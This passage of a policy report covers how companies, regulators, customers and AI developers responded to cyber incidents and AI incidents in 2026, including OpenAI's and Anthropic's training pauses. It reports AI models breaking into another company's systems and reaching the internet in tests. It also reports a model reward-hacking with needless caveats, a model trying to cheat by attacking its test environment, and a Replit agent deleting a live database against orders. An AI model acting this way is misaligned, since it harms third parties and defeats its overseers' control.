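Directors did seem to respond. Compared with similar firms that had not been attacked, companies that lost financial data became 19 percentage points more likely to have their boards explicitly monitor risk, and they cut their chief executives' bonuses. Competitors' shares also fell by 0.4%, so investors took an attack on one firm as news about the whole industry. Companies whose boards had already been monitoring risk lost less. This is the best evidence in the breach studies that alarm changes how firms run themselves, but board oversight does not guarantee better security, and these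 firms were responding to attacks that harmed their own customers.

Most of these reactions were possible only because the law made companies tell people about breaches. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) uses the different times at which American states adopted such laws to estimate that they reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6%. The laws required disclosure but left precautions to companies and customers, so the small effect suggests that publicity alone prevents only a little of the harm.

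### Binding deadlines for federal agencies

The US government has gone further with its own computers. In November 2021 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) began publishing a list of flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. It ordered civilian federal agencies to fix newly listed flaws, usually within two or three weeks. Everyone else can follow the list voluntarily.

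Bitsight, which scans other organisations' systems from outside, compared federal agencies with other organisations in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (2024). Organisations missed CISA's deadlines for more than 60% of the listed flaws Bitsight found on their systems. Federal agencies were more than one and a half times as likely as other organisations to meet the deadlines. Across all organisations, listed flaws disappeared after a median of about six months, compared with more than twenty months for unlisted ones.

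The groups also differ in ways besides the order. CISA scans the agencies' systems, helps with repairs and reports on their progress, so the agencies would probably do better than a small business even without a deadline. Other organisations never agreed to CISA's dates and may have sensible priorities of their own. On the other hand, the list also warns organisations that the directive doesn't cover, which narrows the gap and hides part of the directive's effect.

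Comparing different flaws within the same agencies removes differences in money and staff. In *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000* (2023), CISA said agencies fixed listed flaws nine days sooner on average than unlisted ones, and 36 days sooner on internet-connected systems. But CISA lists a flaw because criminals are using it, and a competent agency would hurry to fix it even if it weren't listed.

On 10 June 2026 CISA tightened the rules with Binding Operational Directive 26-04. Agencies now have three calendar days to fix, disable or disconnect systems with the most serious flaws, partly because hackers are using AI (Satter, 2026, *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*). They must rank flaws by whether the system faces the public, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it would give them. Less urgent flaws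 get 14 days, 60 days or until the next upgrade (陳, 2026, *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補*, iThome).

*CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026), published on Tuesday 27 October, describes an order covering flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. The flaws could let hackers take over a government web server without a password. Organisations around the world were repairing the same flaws without any order from CISA, so it would be valuable to compare them with the agencies. However, the agencies had until early December to adopt the new system in full, and it is too soon to know how often they meet the shorter deadlines.

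### Pipelines before and after the Colonial attack

Colonial Pipeline carries almost half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. In May 2021 criminals encrypted files on its business network, and the company shut the pipeline for five days. Drivers queued for petrol and many filling stations ran dry. Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. Its chief executive told senators that the attackers had used an old remote-access account that needed only a password.

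Pipeline operators had already been warned. In February 2020 CISA published an alert about an attack that had forced a natural gas facility to shut down for two days. At the time, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipeline security as well as airports, relied on voluntary guidelines that asked companies to identify their critical facilities and protect them better. The Government Accountability Office found in 2018 that the operators of at least 34 of the 100 highest-risk pipeline systems had told the TSA those systems had no critical facilities. The TSA had also offered Colonial a voluntary cybersecurity review, which the company postponed, citing the pandemic and an office move.

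Within three weeks of the shutdown, the TSA ordered the most important pipeline companies to report attacks and appoint someone available around the clock to deal with them. In July it ordered them to adopt specific protections. Operators complained that some of the protections didn't suit the equipment that controls pipelines, and in 2022 the TSA began requiring results instead and let companies choose how to achieve them.

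The effect of these orders is hard to separate from the effect of the fear the attack caused. Every operator had watched Colonial lose money and its chief executive face questions in Congress, so many would have improved their security anyway. Counting attacks doesn't help much, since the duty to report them raises the count, and long shutdowns are so rare that a few years without one prove little. The period before the orders is more informative. Despite the guidelines, a published alert and the offer of a review, a critical pipeline still had a remote login that one stolen password could open, although that was among the cheapest weaknesses to fix.

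### Two-factor login

The missing protection at Colonial was two-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password. Large online services have mostly offered it free for years, but most users have not turned it on. A Google engineer said in 2018 that fewer than 10% of active Google accounts used it.

Even a widely publicized attack on Twitter did little to make its users adopt two-factor login. In July 2020 hackers took over the accounts of Barack Obama, Elon Musk and other famous people to promote a Bitcoin fraud. Twitter later reported that the number of accounts using two-factor login grew by about 9% in the second half of that year, but the total was still only 2.3% of active accounts. Users had some reason not to respond, because the hackers got in through Twitter's internal tools and a second login step on users' accounts would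 not have stopped them.

Use rose much further when platforms stopped leaving it to users.

| Platform | When two-factor login was optional | After the platform turned it on or required it |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Fewer than 10% of active accounts in 2018 | Over 150 million more accounts enrolled; break-ins to them fell by half |
| GitHub | About 16.5% of active users in 2022 | Almost 95% of the contributors told to use it in 2023 did so |

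GitHub, where programmers store and share code, acted after attackers hijacked developers' accounts on its npm service and slipped malicious code into widely used packages. Those developers had not turned on two-factor login, and the people who installed their packages were harmed as a result. The warning therefore worked far better on the platform, which could change the login rules for everyone, than on individual developers.

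The figures exaggerate the contrast somewhat. Google began with accounts that already had a backup way to recover access, and their owners may have been more careful than average. GitHub's 16.5% covers all active users, while its 95% covers contributors it chose for the requirement, many of whom had more to lose if they could not contribute. But differences between users could hardly explain a jump of that size.

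Google and GitHub took this precaution voluntarily, since no law required it, although GitHub's users had little choice. An AI company could similarly require human approval by default before an agent spends money or deletes files.

### AI finds flaws faster than people fix them

By mid-November 2026, researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 security flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploited about 1.4% of the flaws, or about 1,400. That share was much the same as before, so the number of flaws under attack roughly doubled.

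Large companies have responded on a similar scale. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any full year before 2026 (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026). Smaller projects cannot keep up so easily. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) describes VulnCheck's review of the flaws that Anthropic's AI had found in other people's software. Anthropic's public record marked 217 as fixed, while maintainers had received reports of 4,866 more. That is a repair rate of about 4%, though some reports were recent and some repairs may not have reached the record.

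A flaw remains dangerous until someone finds it, someone else writes a fix and every user installs it. AI has sped up finding flaws the most, but much of the remaining work falls on maintainers, who are often unpaid, and on users who may not know they run the software. Publishing a fix can increase the danger for users who delay, because attackers can study the change to learn how to exploit the old version. CISA gave this as a reason for its three-day deadline, since AI may shorten the time attackers need.

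Hurrying can also do harm. After a string of technology failures in November 2026, the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that organisations were racing to repair flaws that AI had found, and that the repairs could cause faults. The US director of national intelligence blamed such work for an outage at the National Security Agency. A business that has suffered a failed update has a good private reason to wait and test the next one, but the delay leaves its customers and partners exposed.

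When no fix exists yet, CISA's directive requires agencies to disable a dangerously exposed system or take it off the internet. A private company can do the same, but it immediately loses the system's revenue, while much of the benefit goes to the people an intruder would have reached through that system.

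## What users and business customers did after AI incidents

When OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, its customers could have pulled back by giving up AI, spending less on it, switching suppliers, or keeping the product and restricting what it was allowed to do. Payment records and a government survey from the months before and after the disclosure show no retreat from AI in general or from OpenAI, but they contain very little information on whether customers restricted what the product could do.

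### Who kept paying

The best monthly figures come from Ramp, which provides company cards and bill payment. Ramp's AI Index tracks payments by more than 85,000 American businesses and counts a business as an AI adopter in any month it pays for an AI product.

| Month in 2026 | Paid OpenAI | Paid Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| May | 39.6% | 41.0% |
| June | 39.5% | 42.4% |
| July | 39.7% | 43.5% |
| August | 39.8% | 43.8% |
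| September | 40.6% | 43.7% |
| October | 40.6% | 44.8% |

The June figures are from Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026), the July figures from its *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, the August figures from its *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), and the October figures from Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026). The May and September figures come from subtracting the next month's reported change, so they are approximate.

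OpenAI's share edged up in August, the first full month after the disclosure. It rose by more in September, even though OpenAI disclosed six more safety incidents on September 16 (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The share of businesses paying for any AI reached 56.8% in October, one percentage point higher than in September.

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI grew from 2.9 points in June to 4.2 in October. This doesn't necessarily show customers fleeing OpenAI, because the lead had grown by 1.5 points in June alone, more than in the next four months together. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) had already reported that Anthropic passed OpenAI in April on an older version of the index. Ramp has since changed its method, as it explained in *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, so the April figures don't belong in the table.

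The US Census Bureau covers a much broader set of businesses. Every two weeks it asks 200,000 of them, from a panel of 1.2 million, whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the results over six surveys at a time. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share using AI rose from about 30% in February to 40.7% in the six surveys covering 13 July to 4 October, nearly all of which came after the disclosure.

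AI use also rose among smaller firms. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) puts the national rate of AI use at 19.8% for the two weeks ending 3 May. Even the size group with the lowest use averaged 21.1% in October, so the national rate must have risen.

The Census survey has no question about which supplier a business uses, so its results can't be used to compare OpenAI with Anthropic. Later results will also be harder to interpret. From 19 October, following an executive order, the survey uses the term "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)", and some businesses may answer differently because of the new wording.

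### What a rising total can hide

A steady trend doesn't prove that the incident had no effect, because nobody knows what would have happened without it. Suppose OpenAI's share would otherwise have risen by 0.5 points in August instead of 0.1. The incident would then have left OpenAI with about 340 fewer of the businesses in Ramp's sample, even though its published share still rose. Monthly changes varied by more than that 0.4-point difference both before and after the incident. Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic helps only partly, since a scare about AI agents could hold back both companies, just as the lead-paint recalls hurt toymakers that had recalled nothing. Customers with yearly contracts also may not have had a chance to leave yet.

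Many businesses pay both OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes switching hard to detect. In October, the shares of businesses paying each company added up to 85.4%, but only 56.8% of businesses paid for any AI. At least 28.6% of businesses, or 70% of OpenAI's customers, must therefore have paid both. Any of them could have moved its sensitive work to Anthropic and kept a few OpenAI subscriptions, and Ramp would still have counted it as a customer of both.

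Neither source can show whether customers dropped only their riskiest uses. For example, a firm whose AI agent can change its live customer database might withdraw that permission after the July incident but keep the agent for drafting code. Its risk would fall sharply, but it would still pay its supplier and answer yes to the Census question. A firm that gave its agent more access would look the same in both sources. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out that Ramp's data also miss free tools and AI features inside other software.

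Ramp's breakdown by department comes closest to showing what businesses use AI for. Customer service and support's share of the AI spending Ramp could classify rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, possibly because firms were introducing chatbots. So in the months after the incident, businesses appear to have been extending AI to work that affects their own customers. The breakdown doesn't show what those systems had permission to do.

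### Spending less, mostly to save money

Median AI spending among the heaviest-spending 1% of businesses fell 9.7% in August, from $7,976 to $7,205 per employee, which does look like alarm. These firms provide about 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses.

Ramp offered more ordinary explanations: many engineers take holidays in August, OpenAI and Anthropic had both cut prices, and some businesses had told Ramp that they were making cheaper models the default for all staff. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) reported that the heaviest spenders had peaked in July. In October, however, total AI spending reached a new high, and the top 1% spent 9% more than in September. Ramp revises these figures as late transactions arrive, so small monthly changes deserve little weight.

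Spending can also fall while use grows, if prices drop. In October businesses spent 2.1% more on OpenAI's tokens, the units of text that developers charge for, and 0.5% more on Anthropic's. The average price per token fell by 21% over about the same time, which implies that businesses bought over a quarter more tokens.

According to Fortune (2026), the most advanced models' share of token use fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September. This move to cheaper models could have reduced risk, since the most capable models can do the most damage. The businesses Ramp heard from said the cheaper models were good enough and cited the lower cost, although the timing also fits a reaction to the incident. By October the advanced models' share of *spending* was rising again, from 67.7% to 69.5%.

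Other payment records also show no general retreat. Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (2026), based on another company's card transactions, found that AI spending reached a new high in July. Cawley's *UK small businesses are spending big on Anthropic* (2026) reported a new high among small British firms in October.

### Switching supplier

Businesses can leave an AI supplier fairly easily. Kharazian, in *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, called the cost of switching between OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding tools minimal. Businesses can also use freely downloadable models, often Chinese, through platforms that run them. The share of AI-buying businesses that paid for such platforms was 4.5% in January, 5.8% in June and 6.4% in August. It rose at about the same rate, 0.3 points a month, before and after the incident. In June, 96.4% of the businesses paying for these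 platforms also used OpenAI or Anthropic, so most were adding a supplier.

When companies do explain a switch, they tend to mention cost and control. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and tax information, moved some document review from Anthropic's Claude to a model it had adapted from Alibaba's Qwen. Its technology chief said that a specialised model could do the work for less. The switch was hardly a response to OpenAI's accident, since the work moved away from Anthropic.

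### Company limits on AI agents

There is much less evidence that firms tightened their rules for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as editing files or sending email. Most of it comes from news reports and companies that sell security products.

The clearest case came before the Hugging Face incident, in February 2026, when Wired reported that Meta and other technology firms had restricted OpenClaw, a free agent that can control its user's computer, because they feared for their data. One smaller firm, Valere, banned it and then let its researchers test it on an old computer. These firms acted voluntarily and before anything had gone wrong for them. But reporters look for companies that impose bans, so we can't tell from a handful of examples how common such limits are.

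A business can also keep using agents after a serious accident. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin, SaaStr's founder, was building, even though he had told it to change nothing. Replit then separated its test databases from live ones, which protected its customers without any action on their part. SaaStr's website now offers a guide to AI agents.

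SailPoint, which sells software for controlling access to company systems, commissioned a 2025 survey of 353 IT professionals. Of these, 96% considered AI agents a growing security threat, and 80% said their company's agents had taken unintended actions. Yet 98% of the companies planned to expand their use of agents, and only 44% had policies for securing them. SailPoint gains if people think agents are dangerous, which is a reason to doubt the figures on threats and unintended actions more than the figure on planned expansion.

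Suppliers have also started offering safeguards. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, reported in October that over 100 companies had signed on to an agent-safety platform from Nvidia. Signing on doesn't commit a company to restricting its agents, and Nvidia sells more chips if businesses feel safe using agents.

Some of the best-documented limits on AI use were unrelated to danger. Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (June 2026) reported that Uber had capped its employees' AI use after spending a year's budget for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in four months. A count of companies that limit AI use would therefore include some, like Uber, whose limits were not precautions.

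Usage records suggest that few businesses leave agents to work unsupervised. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) found that businesses' token use falls sharply at weekends, like the rest of their card spending, and that weekend use has not been growing. If agents were working around the clock, use would be more even across the week. The weekend drop might only mean, however, that agents start work when an employee tells them to. Human supervision makes some accidents less likely, but the pattern hasn't changed, so it can't be a response to the July incident.

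### Fear and use together

Surveys found widespread concern about AI well before the incident. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. In an NBC News poll in early March 2026, 57% of registered voters thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, and 34% thought the opposite.

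The same public uses AI often. In the Pew survey, 62% said they interacted with AI at least several times a week. Because 50% were concerned, at least 12% of adults must be both concerned and frequent users, and the real overlap is probably much larger. In October, Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, that near-daily use of AI had more than doubled.

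These surveys don't show whether people who become more afraid of AI then use it less. People may also be worrying about jobs or schools, which they can't protect by closing an account. Gallup found in 2025 that 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development. As the worked example of private and external harm showed, a person can reasonably want such rules and still use a chatbot every day.

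### The campaign to quit ChatGPT

Many users left ChatGPT in early 2026 for reasons other than an AI incident. The QuitGPT campaign began as a protest against OpenAI president Greg Brockman's large donation to a pro-Trump political group and against the US immigration agency's use of OpenAI's technology to screen job applicants. It grew rapidly at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon. Anthropic had just fallen out with the government after seeking assurances that Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

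The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that on 28 February Americans deleted the ChatGPT app at about four times the previous day's rate, a rise of 295%. Downloads of Claude rose by 51% the same day. The rise in deletions doesn't show what share of users left. If one user in 10,000 deletes the app on an ordinary day, a 295% rise would bring that to about four in 10,000. Some of those users may have reinstalled it later, and deleting an app doesn't cancel a subscription.

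Ramp's older index covers a longer period, but only for businesses. OpenAI's share was already falling in January, from 36.8% to 35.9%, according to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*. It fell to about 35.2% in March and 32.3% in April. Anthropic's share rose from 19.5% to 34.4% between January and April, far more than OpenAI lost, so customers leaving OpenAI can't explain most of that growth. On the revised index, OpenAI's share was flat in June and grew slowly after that. Any effect of the boycott on business customers had therefore stopped growing by the summer, and it may always have been small.

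The OpenAI boycott is weak evidence about how people respond to a safety alarm. Its supporters objected mainly to OpenAI's politics and choice of customers, which they could address by switching to Claude. Someone who believed that advanced AI itself was dangerous would gain much less from switching to a similarly capable model. The two motives overlap, though, because opposition to autonomous weapons is partly about danger. The campaign shows that many people will quickly leave an AI product when they dislike what its maker has done and can easily find a replacement.

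### Why the response to the July incident was small

Most customers had little to fear from the breach themselves. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, described it as serious but with limited immediate consequences, and the victim was another company. If customers take precautions because they fear harm to themselves, they should react more when an agent threatens their own data. The restrictions on OpenClaw fit that prediction. SaaStr's continued use of agents fits it less well, although Replit's new safeguard had reduced the danger by then.

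Few businesses abandoned AI, perhaps because it had become too useful to give up, but that can't explain why they stayed with OpenAI when they could switch to Anthropic so cheaply. Businesses also readily cut back on AI when it costs them money. In July, Anthropic's Fable 5 was the most capable model on the market, but it cost about twice as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic. If a higher price can change what businesses buy, a large enough fear of loss should too. The incident probably added little to the losses that most customers expected.

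The incident may even have attracted customers by advertising what OpenAI's models could do. In its account of the attack, OpenAI described them as "powerful, persistent, and collaborative". Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026) reported that one of the models involved was already on sale. That model, GPT-5.6 Sol, earned about a third more from businesses in July than Fable 5 did.

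Sol's lower price is a simpler explanation for that lead, and the disclosure came too late in July to explain most of the month's sales. OpenAI's share rose by only 0.09 points in August, and the larger rise in September came after price cuts. But Ramp reports only the net change, so OpenAI's share would have barely moved if the incident scared away some customers and impressed about as many others enough to sign up.

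## What AI developers did after alarming events

OpenAI's customers barely reacted to the Hugging Face incident, but OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back a larger training run for longer, although no law required either step. Alarm has also led other developers to limit access to models, remove dangerous abilities or shut out vulnerable users. Most of these restrictions were narrow, and several ended within weeks.

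### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

The pause mainly affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards, for example by solving programming problems. A model at this stage may run code and use online tools, and it may learn to cheat if cheating earns the reward. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, described the pause eight days before the company's full account of the attack. The later dates below come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and *Safety overview* (2026).

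| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Late July | Stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-capable tools in research, then restarted jobs one by one |
| 7 August | Slowed work on Astra, an unreleased model, because of its hacking ability |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold |
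| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was dangerous enough to need its strictest safeguards, and judged those safeguards sufficient |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing the slowdown. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the original release date was unclear, so outsiders can't tell how much of that time was delay. The hold on the largest run lasted at most five and a half weeks if it began after OpenAI traced the attack to its own model on 20 July. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold in September.

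OpenAI continued its smaller training runs and most of its research and product development. When it moved projects to more secure systems, it moved safety research first.

OpenAI said the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts estimated that the computing used to investigate the attack cost $4–15 million, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. The lasting expense is monitoring, in which AI systems check what other models think and do. Monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of running the models it checks, but much less than 20% to OpenAI's total computing costs. For example, if OpenAI monitored activity that used half of a training run's computing, the whole run would cost about 10% more.

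Astra's release also came with limits. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations would get the model first, with paying ChatGPT users and outside developers following "in the coming days". Within a month, OpenAI had gone from holding back the whole model to holding back only its most advanced hacking abilities. It gave those to a small group of testers and planned to extend them later to more people who defend computer systems. It also added monitoring that can interrupt a customer's task.

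### How a safety policy turns an alarm into a pause

OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and Astra's hacking ability as reasons for slowing down. It stopped its models from running code in July, before it had reached any conclusion about Astra, and later described the two-week pause as following the incident. The finding about Astra led to further steps, including monitoring whenever that model used tools. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but the July halt is hard to explain except as a response to the incident.

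The finding about Astra mattered because of the Preparedness Framework, a safety policy that OpenAI first published in 2023. It sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and says what OpenAI must do when a model reaches one. The highest threshold is "Critical". A model reaches it in cybersecurity if it can do either of the following:

- find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help
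- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal

OpenAI tests its models against these descriptions. A Critical model needs strong safeguards during development as well as before release. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and advises the company's leaders, according to AINews. In August, OpenAI slowed down when it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. More than three weeks later, it confirmed that Astra was.

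Such a policy helps because a company decides what would count as too dangerous before it has a valuable model waiting for release. After an alarming event, executives who want to slow down can point to an existing promise, and those who disagree must explain why they are breaking it. Alan Chan of GovAI, a research organisation, said that OpenAI's slowdown broadly fitted its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

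But OpenAI writes the thresholds, runs the tests, judges the safeguards and can change the rules. On the day it explained the pause, it also said it was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching the thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The rewrite could make the policy stricter. Much of the old text dated from 2023, and OpenAI was already asking for more evidence of good behaviour during training than before. But the rewrite could also weaken the policy just as it starts to cost money. One test would be to apply both versions to Astra and see which is stricter.

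By contrast, Anthropic said on 14 August that under its policy, its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists changes to the policy, including updated thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps with new biological and chemical weapons.

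METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, later reviewed that report's section on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A threshold can only trigger action if the company accepts that a model has reached it, and here a well-informed outsider was less sure than the company that the models were still below it.

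### Anthropic paused too

Anthropic had already stopped some of its work, although its policy did not require it to. According to its account, Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July for incidents like OpenAI's, found signs that Claude models might have reached the internet during tests, and halted all its cybersecurity tests the same day. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that another Claude model had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its tests.

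Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, disclosed that the company had also paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by then, with new software that blocks attempts to escape a test, but some was still awaiting staff review.

Anthropic kept producing new models. The day after Anthropic disclosed the pause, METR (2026) published its pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, and three weeks later it published one of Claude Opus 5.5.

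Both companies had reasons besides fear to be seen slowing down. Congress was considering new rules, and many of the companies' employees had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that both companies were said to be preparing to go public at valuations of about a trillion dollars. Each seemed to be trying to look more careful than the other without losing customers to a more capable rival.

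Anthropic's earlier restraint is better evidence that alarm alone can make a developer pull back. In February 2026 it noticed that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding needless caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and restarted from an earlier version. In April it found that it was creating training tasks faster than it could check them, so it froze changes to them for about a month. It flagged problems in more than 10% of the tasks and restored those only after fixing them.

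That spring Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. All of this happened before the July incidents, so public anger over them can't explain it. However, the account comes from Anthropic itself, which published it when it had good reason to look careful.

In its spring effort, Anthropic also paid too little attention to tests run by outside companies while it strengthened its own systems. The next failure occurred in those tests, when its models got onto the internet. Anthropic later found a fourth incident of this kind. It then widened its search to about 481 million records and, by its own assessment, found no others as serious.

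### Restrictions on products and information

Developers have also restricted what they sell or publish. These cases differ widely in cost and in how much outsiders were pressing for action.

| Restriction | What prompted it | Duration | Known cost | Outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pause | The break-in and Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks, longer for some runs | Delayed research, continuing cost of monitoring | Bills in Congress, employees' letter |
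| Anthropic's summer pause | Unauthorised access during tests | Several weeks for most of the work | Delayed training and testing | The same |
| Limited release of Mythos Preview | The model's hacking ability | Since April 2026 for versions without safeguards | Lost sales, amount unknown | Scrutiny from regulators |
| Less hacking material in Kimi K3.1 Pro | Fear of misuse | Until somebody retrains the model | 9.5 points on a hacking test | Unclear |
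| Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors | Deaths of young users | Since November 2025 | Chat with under 10% of its users | Lawsuits, regulators, proposed laws |
| Secrecy about weaknesses in encryption | Discoveries by unreleased models | Since 5 December 2026 | Scientific credit, for now | Governments briefed first |

Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026 only to selected organisations. About a week later, OpenAI offered vetted customers a model with looser limits on security work, according to Parameter. By August, the public could buy Anthropic's Fable 5, which has safeguards against hacking, while only selected partners could use Mythos 5 without those safeguards. Anthropic had moved from restricting who could use a very capable model to restricting what most people could do with one. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared Astra's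 staged release with Anthropic's approach to Mythos.

In October, the Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous Kimi model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement. It then let anyone download the model, so a user with enough skill and computing power could train the missing knowledge back in. Even with the lower hacking score, the model led other freely downloadable ones on an independent index in December, Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

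Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, gave up more but took longer. In October 2024 a mother sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The company added safety features, and other families sued. It did not announce an end to open-ended chat for under-18s until late October 2025, when American regulators were investigating and senators were proposing a ban on AI companions for minors. The company said under-18s made up less than 10% of its users.

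The company filed for bankruptcy a year later, but it was also facing lawsuits and strong competition, so the bankruptcy doesn't show that the ban ruined it. The restriction on minors seems likely to remain after the sale, since the company says it won't transfer under-18s' accounts to the buyer.

Most recently, Anthropic and OpenAI did not name the flawed algorithms or publish their methods in their encryption disclosure of 5 December 2026. Withholding these details gives defenders time to replace vulnerable systems and requires little sacrifice from the companies. But the two companies made their discoveries separately, which suggests that another developer could do the same. Secrecy therefore helps only if the people who depend on the encryption replace it before that happens.

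### How often companies restrict or deny

Famous cases are a poor guide to what companies usually do. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (*When AI Fails, What's Next?*, 2026) examined 9,705 entries from three public databases of AI incidents, each represented by one news article. They used a language model to find the responses reported in each article and sort them into eight categories. Four came from an existing list of safety measures, such as testing and staff oversight. They added the other four, shown below, for responses that list did not cover well. The ranges show the lowest and highest figures among the three databases, and an entry can appear in several rows.

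| Reported response | Share of entries with a classified response |
|---|---|
| Legal or regulatory action | 33.5–44.6% |
| Restriction of an AI system or its use | 19.5–25.2% |
| Financial or market response, including compensation | 12.6–15.8% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3.3–4.4% |

These shares leave out the 29% of entries for which the language model found no response to an AI incident. With those entries included, restrictions appear in roughly 14–18% of the total. Not all of the restrictions were voluntary. For example, the study counts OpenAI's 2023 block on ChatGPT in Italy, which followed an order from the country's data protection authority. Compensation is rarer than the third row suggests, because that row includes court-ordered damages and the removal of products from app stores.

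The study relies on news coverage, so it probably misses many restrictions, because companies often repair software quietly and an early article about an incident can't report what the company does later. It probably misses even more avoidance, because reporters can quote a company that denies causing harm, but a company that says nothing may never appear in the news.

Popchanovska and colleagues recorded what articles said companies had done or promised, without checking whether the companies followed through or whether the measures worked. For example, their database still lists a pause at the news site CNET. CNET's parent company paused AI-written articles after readers found errors in them, and in January 2023 CNET told staff it would stop using the AI tool. By February, it was reportedly preparing to use the tool again.

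### Whether the restraint reduced the risk

A pause by itself does little to reduce risk. As Brianna Rosen of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy said, "pacing buys time, not safety". Suppose a developer's training and testing create one unit of risk a week. A two-week pause removes at most 2 of the year's 52 units, about 4%, and none if the developer catches up later. If the developer uses the pause to add safeguards that halve the risk, the remaining 50 weeks create 25 units instead of 50. But if its next models are twice as dangerous, the total for those weeks returns to 50.

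OpenAI has some evidence that it used the time well. In a simulation based on the July incident, it gave models very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they would cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, tried to in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol.

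These are OpenAI's own tests, and they compare two models that differ in many ways. Some of the improvement came from work that began long before the incident, so the tests can't show how much the pause contributed. Astra is also much better at hacking than Sol, so each failure could do more damage.

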